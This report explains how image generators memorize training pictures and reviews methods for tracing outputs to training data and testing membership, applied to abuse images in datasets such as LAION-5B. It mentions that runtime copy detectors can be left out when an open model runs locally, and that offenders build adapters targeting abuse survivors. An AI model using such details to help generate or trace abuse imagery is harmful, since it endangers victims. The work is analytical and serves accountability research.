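Some systems check for signs of copying while the model is generating a picture. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Broken Memories* that when Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduces a memorized picture, it changes the image by unusually large amounts from one step to the next. Their software limits these changes when they leave the normal range. In their tests, it eliminated memorized outputs and added about a hundredth of a second per picture. But it does not remove anything from the model's weights, so a person who runs an open model on their own computer can leave it out.

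Checking at every step gives a detector many chances to raise a false alarm. Jing, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Valid Early Detection of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, set a limit on the probability of any false alarm during a whole run. They took 383 runs that had not ended in copies, recorded the highest suspicion score in each, and put these scores in order. For a limit of 5%, the threshold is the score in position

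⌈(383 + 1) · (1 − 0.05)⌉ = 365.

If a new harmless run comes from the same source as the 383, its highest score has at most a 5% chance of exceeding this threshold. On a small CIFAR-10 model, one version of the detector caught 99.6% of copies with a false-alarm rate of 5.0%, and the other caught 99.8% with a rate of 4.4%. In one example, the detector raised the alarm at step 8 of 18.

The guarantee covers only false alarms, and the high detection rate comes from an easy test. The team counted an output as a copy if its similarity to a training picture was above 0.9 and as new if it was below 0.5, and left out everything in between, which probably includes many partial copies.

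Detection is also harder because copies are rare. If one output in 10,000 were a copy, a detector with a 5% false-alarm rate would produce only about one correct alarm in 500. That may be acceptable if an alarm only makes the system start again with different noise, but an alarm would not be enough to show that a particular output reproduces a particular photograph.

### What this means for abuse images

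Image models may be more likely to reproduce abuse images that have circulated widely, because a crawler is likely to collect more copies of them. This is an inference from how models reproduce harmless pictures. No study appears to have measured whether Stable Diffusion or any other generator reproduces abuse images from its training data.

In the segment of LAION-5B with published figures, Stanford's neighbour search found at most eight copies of any picture, whereas most of the pictures that Nasr and colleagues recovered appeared at least 100 times. But Stanford's count excludes the rest of the dataset and all dead links. Eight copies were enough in the CIFAR-10 experiments, but this doesn't show that eight would be enough in LAION-5B, because eight is a vastly larger share of 10,000 pictures than of billions.

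Theory alone cannot show whether a model is likely to memorize abuse images. They combine features that rarely appear together in the data, so they may have few close neighbours, which could make them easier to memorize. They may also share many features with the millions of pornographic pictures and ordinary photographs in the data, which could lead the model to blend them with other pictures instead of memorizing them. But if common parts make a picture easier to memorize, as Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues found, this resemblance could increase the risk. The strongest effect may differ from picture to picture.

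Developers can reduce the risk without resolving this. Removing near-duplicates from the whole dataset, including the altered copies that exact hashes miss, would reduce the number of copies of repeated abuse images, even those on no hash list, without anyone having to recognise them first. At least one copy of each unlisted picture would still remain, and Webster's partial copies and the three unique pictures from Imagen show that what remains can be enough for a model to reproduce a picture.

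The experiments with a few hundred face photographs suggest that copying is far more likely in a model adapted with a small collection of pictures than in a general model. A hosting site that distributes a model adapted on abuse images may therefore be distributing a model that can output near copies of them, even if the original model could not.

Only an authorised organisation could lawfully test this on abuse images. It could run a survival test like the one López Amado and colleagues used on its own collection and report only the scores. It would also need comparable images that were certainly not in the training data, because some pictures survive longer than others in any model. A high score would be evidence that the model had retained the picture, but a low score would not rule out an effect on what the model generates.

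## Can a generated picture be traced to particular training pictures?

To measure counterfactual influence, the difference that leaving out training pictures would have made to an output, researchers choose a number *m* that describes the output. They train one model on the full dataset and another on the same dataset without a set of pictures *S*, then take the difference:

influence of *S* = *m*(model trained without *S*) − *m*(model trained on everything)

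*S* can be one picture, every copy of that picture, or all the pictures from one website. A common choice for *m* is the model's loss on the generated picture, which is the model's average error in estimating noise that researchers have added to the picture. If the loss rises after the removal, the second model represents the picture less well. Researchers can also have both models generate a picture from the same caption and starting noise, and measure how different the results look. This comparison works because two diffusion models trained separately on the same data usually turn the same noise into nearly the same picture, as Georgiev, Vendrow and colleagues found in *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023).

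Measuring the influence of every picture in LAION-5B separately would take 5.85 billion training runs. Pictures can also influence a model jointly, and ten pictures form 1,023 possible groups. Training models on random parts of the dataset and fitting a score to each picture takes fewer runs, but may still take tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023). Practical methods therefore estimate influence from one or a few trained models.

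### Estimating the effect without retraining

Influence functions, a technique from statistics, start from the finished model. They estimate how its weights would shift if one training picture counted slightly less, then extrapolate to removing the picture completely. For a training picture *x*ⱼ, a generated picture *x̂* and a dataset of *N* pictures, the estimate is

change in *m* ≈ (1/*N*) · ∇*m*(*x̂*)ᵀ · *H*⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(*x*ⱼ)

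The last term, ∇ℓ(*x*ⱼ), is a list with one number per weight, giving how the loss on the training picture changes as that weight changes. *H*, the Hessian, describes how sharply the loss on the whole dataset curves around the trained weights. Where it curves sharply, removing one picture moves the weights little, because moving them further would quickly raise the loss on the other pictures. The first term, ∇*m*(*x̂*), is a similar list that converts the movement of the weights into a change in the measure.

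In a model with a single weight, these are ordinary numbers. If the dataset has 1,000 pictures, the two gradients are 2 and 6, and the curvature is 4, the estimated change is

2 · (1/4) · 6 / 1,000 = 0.003.

Real networks have far too many weights for this calculation. Even the small network used in *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2025) has 35.7 million weights, so its Hessian would have 1.3 × 10¹⁵ entries and fill about five petabytes.

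TRAK multiplies each gradient by a table of random numbers to get a much shorter list, which roughly preserves how similar the gradients are to one another. In tests by Park and colleagues on an image classifier and a language model, TRAK matched the accuracy of methods that train thousands of models, at 100 to 1,000 times the speed. D-TRAK, another team's version for diffusion models, replaces the loss in the formula with the squared size of the network's output. It often works much better than TRAK, but nobody has a good theoretical explanation for this.

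*Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec, Immer and colleagues, 2024) keeps the full gradients and simplifies the Hessian instead. It treats each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of the Hessian using two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, this reduces the number of entries from about 69 billion to about 524,000.

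To test this method, the researchers removed the 2% or 10% of training pictures with the highest estimated influence and retrained the model. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-2, a 5,000-picture subset of CIFAR-10. Removing these pictures increased the loss on the generated pictures more than removing those chosen by TRAK or D-TRAK. The method was also less sensitive than TRAK and D-TRAK to a constant that keeps the calculation stable. Finding a good value of that constant for TRAK and D-TRAK can require retraining many models, which they are meant to avoid.

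The method was much better at finding influential pictures than at predicting how much the loss would change. It often predicted that removing a group of pictures would reduce the loss, but removal mostly increased it. The researchers conclude that questions that require numerical accuracy, such as those about copyright infringement, need better methods.

### Making the model forget the output

One could also make the model unlearn each training picture in turn and check how well it still represents the generated one. This would take a separate round of unlearning for every training picture. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2024), in *Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images*, reversed the roles. They made the model unlearn the generated picture once, then looked for training pictures that it had begun to forget as well:

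θ′ = θ + (α/*N*) · *F*⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(*x̂*)

score of *x*ⱼ = ℓ(*x*ⱼ, θ′) − ℓ(*x*ⱼ, θ)

The first line changes the weights θ so that the loss on the generated picture rises, with α setting the size of the step. *F*, the Fisher information, works much like the Hessian and limits changes to weights that matter for the rest of the data. The second line gives a training picture a high score if the model's loss on it has also risen. When the researchers left out *F*, the pictures they found were no more influential than randomly chosen ones.

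The test used MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs. For each of 110 generated pictures, the team removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 training pictures with the highest scores and trained a new model from scratch. It repeated this for each rival method. Few other studies can check their results this thoroughly.

Wang and colleagues also tested versions of Stable Diffusion that had been adapted to one or a few pictures. Because they knew which pictures had been used, they could check whether the method found them among 100,000 others from LAION. For pictures of objects, unlearning did about as well as a specially trained similarity search, and for artistic styles it did clearly better. But tracing is much easier in a model adapted to a few pictures than in one that has learned from billions.

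### From hours to milliseconds

The unlearning method took more than two hours per generated picture because it had to run the model repeatedly on every training picture. In *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025) used it to train a faster method. They first improved the slow method with a better approximation of *F*. Then they applied it to 5,000 generated pictures, ranking the 10,000 most similar training pictures for each, and trained a small network whose embeddings reproduce these rankings. Once the training pictures have embeddings, the faster method attributes a generated picture by searching for the training pictures with the most similar ones.

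The table gives the results of retraining on MSCOCO. The loss figures are in thousandths, and higher means that the method found more influential pictures:

| Method of choosing pictures | Time per generated picture | Rise in loss, 500 removed | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | None | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Similarity of DINO embeddings | 0.01 seconds | 4.8 | 8.1 |
| TRAK | 3.8 minutes | 5.2 | 7.1 |
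| D-TRAK | 47 seconds | 5.4 | 9.6 |
| Unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.6 | 9.8 |
| Improved unlearning | 2.3 hours | 5.8 | 10.7 |
| Fast Data Attribution | 0.02 seconds | 5.3 | 9.4 |

Removing pictures at random raised the loss by 3.5 whether the team removed 500 or 4,000, so retraining itself must cause this rise. The likely reason is that a picture fits the model that generated it better than any other model. When the team removed the pictures that improved unlearning ranked highest, the loss rose above this 3.5 by another 2.3 for the top 500 and 7.2 for the top 4,000. Influence on these outputs was therefore spread over thousands of photographs, although the top 500 mattered more per picture than the rest.

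Fast Data Attribution kept about 80% of the improved method's effect in roughly 1/400,000 of the time. DINO, a general image model that uses no information about the generator, achieved 54% for 500 pictures and 63% for 4,000. Similarity is a useful clue to influence, at least for large groups, but searching by similarity misses much of what the better methods find.

How the methods rank also depends on the measure. Removing the 4,000 training pictures chosen by either unlearning method affected the loss more than removing the 4,000 chosen by D-TRAK. But when the team regenerated the pictures from the same noise, removing D-TRAK's choices changed the pixels more.

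The team then applied Fast Data Attribution to Stable Diffusion 1.4. Retraining that model was too expensive, so the team tested only whether the fast search ranked pictures as the slow method did. The two methods could agree and still both be wrong about which pictures influenced Stable Diffusion's output. For each test image, the slow method ranked only the 100,000 most similar pictures, so it could not find an influential picture that looked different and had a different caption. The candidates came from LAION-400M, whereas the developers of Stable Diffusion used parts of LAION-5B, so some candidates may never have been in the training set.

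Fast Data Attribution learns only to rank training pictures by their importance to the output, so the picture it ranks first could have been essential or barely more important than a million others.

### Testing predictions on random halves

Besides removing the top-ranked pictures, researchers can check an attribution method with the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well the method predicts the effect of training on a random part of the dataset. They draw many random subsets, each usually half the data, and train models on them. For every subset, they add up the scores the method gave to the pictures in it. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the results measured from the trained models. It is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated.

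Suppose a method gives four pictures, A to D, scores of 5, 3, 1 and 0. It predicts totals of 8 for the half AB, 6 for AC, 3 for BD and 1 for CD. If retraining shows that AB works best, followed by AC, CD and BD, the last two are the wrong way round. With differences in rank of 0, 0, 1 and 1, the score is

1 − 6 · (0² + 0² + 1² + 1²) / (4 · (4² − 1)) = 0.8.

Real scores are far lower. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 64 random halves of each dataset, three times per half to average out some of the randomness in training. These are the scores for generated pictures:

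| Method | Needs the model | CIFAR-2 | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | No | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Patch comparison | No | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| TRAK | Yes | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| D-TRAK | Yes | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The team's own method, patch comparison, needs the training pictures but not the model. The software adds noise to the generated picture, cuts out a small square around each pixel, and compares it with squares from the training pictures. It weights each training square much as the ideal denoiser weights whole pictures, so that close matches count most. To score each training picture, it adds up the weights of the 100 best squares in that picture, over all positions and several noise levels. A user can see which parts of a training picture contributed most to its score.

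The method came close to D-TRAK without using any information about the model. But even D-TRAK's best score of 0.19 is a weak correlation. Chance is probably part of the reason, because training twice on the same data gives somewhat different models. If an output depends little on which half of the training data was used, most of its variation between models is random.

Zhao and colleagues also removed the 1,000 pictures that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. This time, removing patch comparison's picks changed the pixels of the regenerated pictures slightly more than removing D-TRAK's did, while removing D-TRAK's had a slightly larger effect on CLIP similarity. But 1,000 pictures are a fifth of the CIFAR-2 training set, so this is weak evidence about whether an output can be traced to one picture or a few.

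Because patch comparison ignores the model, it gives the same answer for every model trained on the same dataset. The researchers describe it as a "principled guess". If a developer had filtered out a picture before training, the method could still rank that picture first. *FrED* (Aivalis, Klampanos and colleagues, 2026) also works without the model, but adds facts about painters, such as their teachers and artistic movements. On a collection of paintings, this gave a higher LDS than similarity alone, but a slightly lower one than methods that use gradients. A link between two painters can help to rank candidates, but it is not evidence that a model learned from either.

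### Comparing how two models remove noise

Liu, Serrà and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution*, argue that many methods measure the wrong thing, because a change in loss does not always mean a change in what the model generates. At each step, a diffusion model estimates its "score", the direction in which to change a noisy picture to make it more likely. The researchers define influence as the average squared difference between the scores of two models, one trained with the picture *x*ⱼ and one without:

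τ(*x*ⱼ, *x̂*) = average of ‖*s*(*x̂* + noise) − *s*₋ⱼ(*x̂* + noise)‖²

They estimate this without training the second model, by comparing gradients for the training picture and the generated one, using the same noise for both. Accuracy fell by 9.2% with separate noise, but changed by less than 1% when they added back two correction terms that the derivation calls for.

This slow method, called TID, is then used to train a fast one, TIDE. TIDE computes embeddings from the generator's internal activity, so it needs no separate image model. It can attribute a picture faster than the generator produces one.

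For each method, the researchers pooled the top 2% of training pictures for every test output, removed them all and retrained. They compared the results with those of removing the same number at random. The table shows the probability that an output changed more after the targeted removal than after the random one, averaged over four measures of similarity. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance:

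| Method | CIFAR-10 | ArtBench-10 | MSCOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of DINO embeddings | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| MUCS, an unlearning method | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| TID | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| TIDE | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 |

On the two simpler datasets, TID and TIDE were far better than similarity search. On MSCOCO, which is closest to web data because its pictures have captions, TIDE's advantage over DINO was smaller than the uncertainty in the results. Pooling the removals also makes the test less specific, since an output may have changed because of pictures the method picked for other outputs.

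Retraining tests have covered only generators trained on up to roughly 100,000 pictures. In those tests, the best methods find groups of training pictures that affect the output more than random groups do, but they do not reliably predict how large the effect is. No comparable test exists for a generator trained on billions of pictures.

### Ten copies, of which three are enough

Even perfect estimates for single pictures can give the wrong answer for a group. Suppose a dataset has ten near-identical copies of a picture, and a model needs at least three of them to reproduce it. Removing any one copy leaves nine, so nothing changes and each copy has an influence of exactly zero. TRAK and influence functions estimate the effect of a group by adding up the scores of its members, which gives zero here for any number of copies:

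| Copies removed | Copies left | Can the model reproduce the picture? | Change predicted by adding up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | Yes | None |
| 7 | 3 | Yes | None |
| 8 | 2 | No | None |
| 10 | 0 | No | None |

The Shapley value, a method from game theory, divides the credit differently. It adds the pictures in random order and credits the one that brings about the effect. Here that is always the third copy added, and each copy is equally likely to be third, so each gets a tenth of the credit. This credits the copies as a group more fairly, but adding up the values still wrongly predicts that removing one copy weakens the effect by 10% and removing eight by 80%, when the true figures are zero and 100%.

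A test on random halves could easily miss the problem. If each copy has an even chance of being in the half, the probability that fewer than three are included is

(1 + 10 + 45) / 1,024 ≈ 5.5%.

Of 64 random halves, only three or four would be expected to lack the effect. With 100 copies, practically none would.

Redundancy also explains how a model can output a near copy of a training picture without depending on any single file. Most of the pictures that Carlini and colleagues recovered from Stable Diffusion in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* were heavily duplicated in the training data, and deleting one copy would probably have changed almost nothing. The same may be true of an abuse image that appears several times in a dataset, so a useful test of its influence has to remove every copy at once, including resized ones. For some questions, the test would also have to remove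 other pictures of the same victim.

### Outputs that no single source explains

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found a way to remove a source's influence exactly without retraining. A source could be one picture or all the pictures of one person. They trained a set of separate diffusion models, using each source to train a different combination of them, and averaged the models' noise estimates at every step of generation. To remove a source, they switched off every model trained on it and generated the picture again from the same noise.

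Four models are enough for six sources if a different pair is trained on each source: 1–2, 1–3, 1–4, 2–3, 2–4 and 3–4. Switching off models 1 and 2 removes the first source completely but leaves at least one model trained on each of the others. Most of the researchers' sets had 22 models, which allow 705,432 combinations of eleven.

Switching off models to remove one source also weakens others, since the source in models 1 and 3 now affects the output only through model 3. Some of the change in the output therefore comes from weakening those other sources. This makes the method better at showing that a source had little effect than that it had a large one.

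The researchers repeated this for every source and recorded the largest change, which they call the counterfactual radius. An output with a radius of zero is unattributable, because removing any single source leaves every pixel unchanged. To test a set of models that drew black-and-white digits, they sorted 59,984 digits into 190 sources of about 316 each. They found that 14 of the 3,731 outputs were unattributable.

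Exact matches like these are rare, and they are unlikely in colour pictures because any tiny change in shade counts as a difference. But the average radius shrank as the training sets grew. If that trend continued to 100 million pictures, the changes would be too small to see. This is a bold extrapolation, because the largest set in the study had 162,770 pictures, about 600 times fewer. The trend also describes averages, and an unusual picture with a distinctive caption may have a strong effect even in a huge dataset.

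Resemblance also became less informative. In models trained on 8,192 digits, the researchers found training digits that looked almost exactly like an output, but removing one often made no visible difference, presumably because many others could take its place.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues similarly found that when they trained models on random halves of a large enough dataset, the probability of generating a given output was almost the same whichever half they used. This fits Kadkhodaie and colleagues' finding that models with no training pictures in common can produce nearly identical faces.

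An unattributable output may still depend on the training data, because Dai and Gifford removed only one source at a time. Removing many together could change the output completely. Duplicates can also make an output look unattributable. They deleted duplicate digits before the test, but in an uncleaned web dataset, an output that nearly copied a picture with 100 duplicates could have a radius of almost zero if each file counted as a separate source. An investigator who found a small radius would need to look for duplicates before concluding that the model had only learned something general.

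### What it would take to trace an abuse image

All these methods need the training pictures, or at least embeddings computed from them, and most also need the model's weights. Outsiders usually have neither for a commercial generator. Stable Diffusion's weights are public, but many of the links to its training pictures no longer work, and no method can score a missing picture. If the most influential picture had disappeared, the method would give another picture the highest score.

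An authorised organisation that wanted to trace abuse images could start from generated ones that the police had already seized, so nobody would have to create new ones. It could then score selected training pictures instead of the whole dataset. At the speed of the MSCOCO experiment, the unlearning method would take less than three minutes on one processor to score 2,236 pictures, compared with about 13 years for all 5.85 billion entries in LAION-5B. Both would take longer with Stable Diffusion, which is a larger model. As with a survival test, the organisation would also need scores for comparable pictures from outside the training data.

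A high score would be a reason to investigate a picture further, but Liu and colleagues warn that attribution scores alone do not establish copying or a right to compensation. Low scores for individual pictures would be even harder to interpret. If an authorised organisation wanted to estimate how much all the abuse images in LAION-5B together contributed to Stable Diffusion's abilities, adding up their individual scores could give a total near zero even if the images contributed a great deal as a group.

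## Can it be shown that one person's pictures were used or had an effect?

People who suspect that a model learned from their pictures usually care little about which ones it used, and it is easier to show that at least one was used than that a particular one was. If a dataset lists five pictures of someone, and each independently had a 70% chance of reaching the model, the chance that at least one did is 1 − 0.3⁵, or 99.8%. The real figure could be lower, because all five may have been on the same website, which closed before the developer downloaded anything. Influence is harder to test for a person than for a single picture, because the experimenter has to remove all of the person's pictures, and some may have captions that don't name the person.

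| Claim | What would establish it | Who could obtain the evidence | What can be mistaken for proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed | An entry whose recorded hash matches the picture | Anyone with the dataset and the picture; for abuse imagery, an authorised body | A caption with the person's name |
| Trained on | The developer's record of the files it used | The developer, or a court that orders disclosure | An entry in the dataset, or a high score on a membership test |
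| Reproducible | An output that nearly copies a distinctive picture | Anyone who can run the model; for abuse imagery, an authorised tester | A general likeness |
| Influential | Different results from models trained with and without all the person's pictures | A developer that can afford to retrain | A likeness, or a high attribution score |

A name in a caption is weak evidence even for the first claim. Verma and colleagues looked up people and art styles in LAION's captions and found that only about 60% of the pictures showed the person or style named in the caption. Retraining, at the other end of the table, takes so much computation that even Wang and colleagues did it only with a small model.

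Most disputes are about the second claim. Commercial developers rarely publish records of their training files, so researchers have tried to work out from the model itself which files were used.

### Looking for traces of one picture

In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) defined the basic task as determining whether a given record was in a model's training data by querying the model. They trained a second model to recognise how the first behaves differently on records it was trained on. One of their datasets came from hospital discharges, where a person's presence in the data is itself sensitive.

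The simplest test of whether a diffusion model was trained on a picture is to add noise to the picture and measure the model's loss, which tends to be lower for training pictures. Intermediate amounts of noise work best, because a little noise is easy to remove from any picture, and too much leaves hardly anything of the picture.

Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2025), in *CDI*, tried four such tests on eight large diffusion models. They set each test to raise false alarms for 1% of unused pictures, so random guessing would have found 1% of the training pictures. The best test found 2.18% on average and 5.57% on the model where it worked best. If a picture is as likely as not to have been in the training data, a positive result from a test with the average hit rate raises the probability from 50% to only

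2.18 / (2.18 + 1) ≈ 69%.

These models had trained on at most 1.3 million pictures. Tests on a model trained on billions would probably do worse.

Most tests also need access to the inside of the model. *Towards Black-Box Membership Inference Attack for Diffusion Models* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents one that needs only a service's function for making variations of an uploaded picture. This lets more people run a test, but they still need to know how often it wrongly identifies a picture as training data.

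### Why nobody can calculate the risk of a false accusation

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that this error rate is out of reach for large commercial models. For a picture *x*, the rate is

false-positive rate = probability that the test flags *x*, given that the developer trained the model without *x*

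To measure the false positive rate of a test for whether a picture was used in training, an accuser would have to train many versions of the model without that picture and count how often the test still flags it. The accuser doesn't know the rest of the training data or the exact training procedure, and could not afford the training.

Researchers usually estimate the test's false-positive rate by running it on other pictures known not to be in the model's training data. Zhang and colleagues give an invented example in which this estimate is wrong. In it, half of all models trained without *x* fit it well by chance, while no model fits any of the comparison pictures well. The estimated false-positive rate is therefore zero, but the true rate for *x* is 50%.

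The comparison pictures may also differ from the disputed one in ways that affect the test. Many researchers use material published after the developer finished collecting data. Newer articles mention newer events, and newer photographs may show newer fashions or come from better cameras, so a model may respond to them differently from older material even if it trained on neither. *Copyright Infringement Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Differential Privacy* (2025) uses a test collection with only three to six pictures for each person, building or artwork. The collection includes 91 people the researchers count as infringed and 100 they count as not infringed, but the second group's pictures come from recent uploads, so a good result could partly reflect the pictures' age.

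Choosing pictures from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the difference between the two groups, but the test then covers only pictures from just before that date. The developer may also have copied the website a year earlier, in which case none of those pictures were in the training data.

Another approach compares a published work with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne. A model that never trained on the books would still assign the published name a higher probability, because its training data included reviews, fan pages and encyclopaedia articles about Harry Potter. Photographs have the same problem. Once a picture is online, other people crop, repost and imitate it, and the model may have learned from those versions. People also tend to publish their better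 pictures, so the unpublished ones are not a random sample.

### Evidence that avoids this problem

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof. In the first, the owner picks a random marker from a large set, such as a meaningless string of characters, and hides it in the material before publishing it. Later, the owner ranks all the possible markers by how well the model fits them. If the real one is among the best *k* of *N*, the false-positive rate is at most

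*k* / *N*

If a marker is chosen at random from 1,000 possible ones, the chance that a model that never saw it will rank it in the top ten is at most 1%. The test doesn't require retraining a model, because without exposure to the marker, a model is no more likely to rank it highly than any of the others. A watermark, a faint pattern spread through the material according to a random key, works in a similar way.

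Both methods require the owner to act before publication, so they cannot help with pictures that are already online. A survivor of abuse normally had no control over publication.

The third kind of proof is extraction, or getting the model to output the item itself. If someone tries *P* prompts and the model could plausibly have answered with any of *U* equally likely outputs, the false-positive rate is roughly *P* / *U*. With a thousand prompts and a trillion plausible outputs, that is one in a billion. Nobody can count the plausible outputs, but the formula shows why a distinctive picture is better evidence. A near copy of a family in a cluttered living room is very unlikely to arise by chance, but a plain portrait on a white background might. For abuse images, extraction means generating illegal material, so Kale and colleagues call for extraction techniques that do not rely on prompting.

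If extraction fails, the model may still have trained on the picture.

### Which picture did the test detect?

A test may flag a picture that was not used because the model trained on a similar one. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that tests frequently flagged unused items that resembled training items. They imagine a trial in which the accused company discredits an auditor's positive result by showing how often the test fails on similar items. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) likewise concludes that a positive score is not valid proof of an individual copyright or licensing claim, because the model may have trained on a near-duplicate instead.

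This objection is weaker for the person pictured than for a copyright owner. If the test detected a cropped copy of someone's picture, the developer still used a picture of that person. But the objection remains serious when the similar picture shows somebody else, perhaps in the same pose or against the same background.

Counting near-duplicates as training items does not make the tests reliable. *What Really is a Member?* (2025) shows that even under this looser definition, someone who can influence the training data can make the tests wrongly indicate that an item was used or that it was not. A dishonest claimant or developer could exploit this.

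People whose work was used can show this more easily if the training data contains several copies of it. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled experiment with the language model OLMo 2, found that works became testable once they appeared four to eight times in the training data. For most other material, the model showed some trace of training, but the error rates were "unacceptable for an individual accusation". The tests did better on short forum posts if the researchers had unused posts of the same kind for comparison. The experiment used text, so the number of copies needed may be different for pictures.

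### Would testing all of a person's pictures together help?

A signal too weak to detect in one picture may show up in the average of many. Dubiński and colleagues propose a method called CDI, which needs a set of published pictures that the owner suspects the developer used and an equally large set of unpublished pictures of the same kind. A trusted third party runs several membership tests on all the pictures and trains a scoring model on part of the results. It then uses the rest to check whether the published pictures score higher than the unpublished ones. It reports a finding only if a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

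CDI needed as few as 70 published pictures for a model trained on the 80,000 pictures of COCO, and 2,000 for a model trained on 1.3 million higher-resolution pictures. The required number increased with the size of the training set, so a model trained on LAION-5B would probably be harder to test. But CDI often worked even when the developer had used only part of the collection.

Few people have enough pictures for this. When independent pictures are averaged, the signal grows roughly with the square root of their number. If 2,000 pictures just reach the 1% level, 20 pictures give a signal one tenth as strong, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 41% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues got almost the same figure, 38% to 40%, when they tested sets of pictures that no model had used. If 70 pictures just reach the 1% level, the figure for seven would be about 23%.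 Real results would probably be worse, because the scoring model would also have too few examples to learn from.

The claimant would also have to hand over private pictures. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) found that an earlier collection test, designed to detect stolen models, could lead to false accusations against developers unless the owner revealed many private samples.

CDI raised no false alarms in its own paper's tests, but those tests split public datasets at random, so the pictures used in training and those left out were comparable. Zhang and colleagues object that success under these conditions does not establish the error rate for a commercial model. A photographer who had published a random half of a large archive would come close to these conditions, but a private person's posted and unposted photographs are much less likely to be comparable.

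*Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to create a substitute for the missing comparison set. The software recreates each suspect picture with a different type of image generator and treats the results as pictures the developer cannot have used. It also passes the originals through the generator's compression, so that both groups have the same technical flaws. It then uses the membership scores to estimate what share of the originals the developer used.

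With 1,000 pictures, the estimates for four models that build pictures from tokens were off by 6 to 13 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the statistical method. For the only diffusion model, the average error was 22 to 28 points with 1,000 pictures and 22 to 48 points with 100. Always guessing 50% would give an average error of 25 points if the true shares were spread evenly between 0 and 100%.

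Łapacz and colleagues also left out cases in which the developer had used none of the pictures, arguing that earlier methods already cover this question. But this case matters most for an accusation, because if the method gave 20% when the true figure was zero, an innocent developer would be accused. Ordinary researchers also could not lawfully apply the method to abuse images, since repainting them would create new ones.

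*Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that produces a list of probable training items and limits the rate of false identifications, rather than judging each item separately. This would be useful to a publisher with thousands of articles, but much less useful to someone with one picture on the list, who cannot tell whether that picture is one of the mistakes.

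### How many pictures does a model need to imitate someone?

A model can learn what a person looks like without memorizing any single picture. Verma and colleagues call the number of training pictures this takes the imitation threshold, and they estimated it by comparing different people in models that had already been trained.

For each person, they searched LAION's captions for the name and used face-recognition software to estimate how many of the pictures really showed that person. They then measured how closely the generated faces matched those in the training pictures. Finally, they sorted the people by number of pictures and used an algorithm to find the first point at which the average likeness jumped. They did the same for art styles:

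| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical art styles | Modern art styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

To check the result, 15 people rated generated portraits of 40 celebrities, half above the threshold and half below. Their judgements agreed with the threshold for 33 of the 40 (82.5%).

The method depends on three assumptions. First, the people in a group must be interchangeable, so that the model's results for a celebrity with 300 pictures show what it would have done with 300 pictures of another celebrity in the group. Second, no other factor can affect both the number of pictures and the likeness. Third, every picture of a person must contribute equally to what the model learns.

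The third assumption is doubtful, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. One celebrity had 706 pictures but was alone in only six, and the model imitated her poorly. Among people with fewer than 1,000 pictures, politicians had about twice as many solo pictures as celebrities, which may explain their lower threshold. Names also caused errors. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 pictures, yet the model produced a good likeness. Another 12,177 pictures were listed under the spelling "Thandie".

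Verma and colleagues conclude that the models cannot imitate anything that appears fewer than 200 times. This is too strong, since three of their own thresholds for art styles are below 200. The threshold also marks a jump in an average, so a model might still imitate a particular person who has fewer pictures.

It is still good evidence that early versions of Stable Diffusion could not draw most private people from their names. Abuse images are even less likely to lead to this kind of imitation, because their captions probably seldom give the victim's real name. LAION matched at least 788 links in the English part of LAION-5B, and about 30% to 46% of them would have to show the same person to reach the thresholds of 234 and 364. That count excludes altered copies and the person's ordinary photographs, but few survivors are likely to be above the threshold. A model may still have memorized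 a picture of someone far below it, since three pictures recovered from Imagen each appeared only once in the training data.

### Models adapted to one person

These numbers don't apply to a model that somebody has adapted to one individual, for which a handful of pictures can be enough. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). It leaves the original weights *W* of a layer unchanged and adds an adjustment made from two much smaller tables:

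*W*′ = *W* + *B* · *A*

For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, *W* has 262,144 numbers. If *B* and *A* are each eight numbers wide, they have 8,192 together, about 3% as many. The adapter is a file of a few megabytes that others can combine with the same original model. Offenders make adapters that target particular children and survivors of abuse, according to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026).

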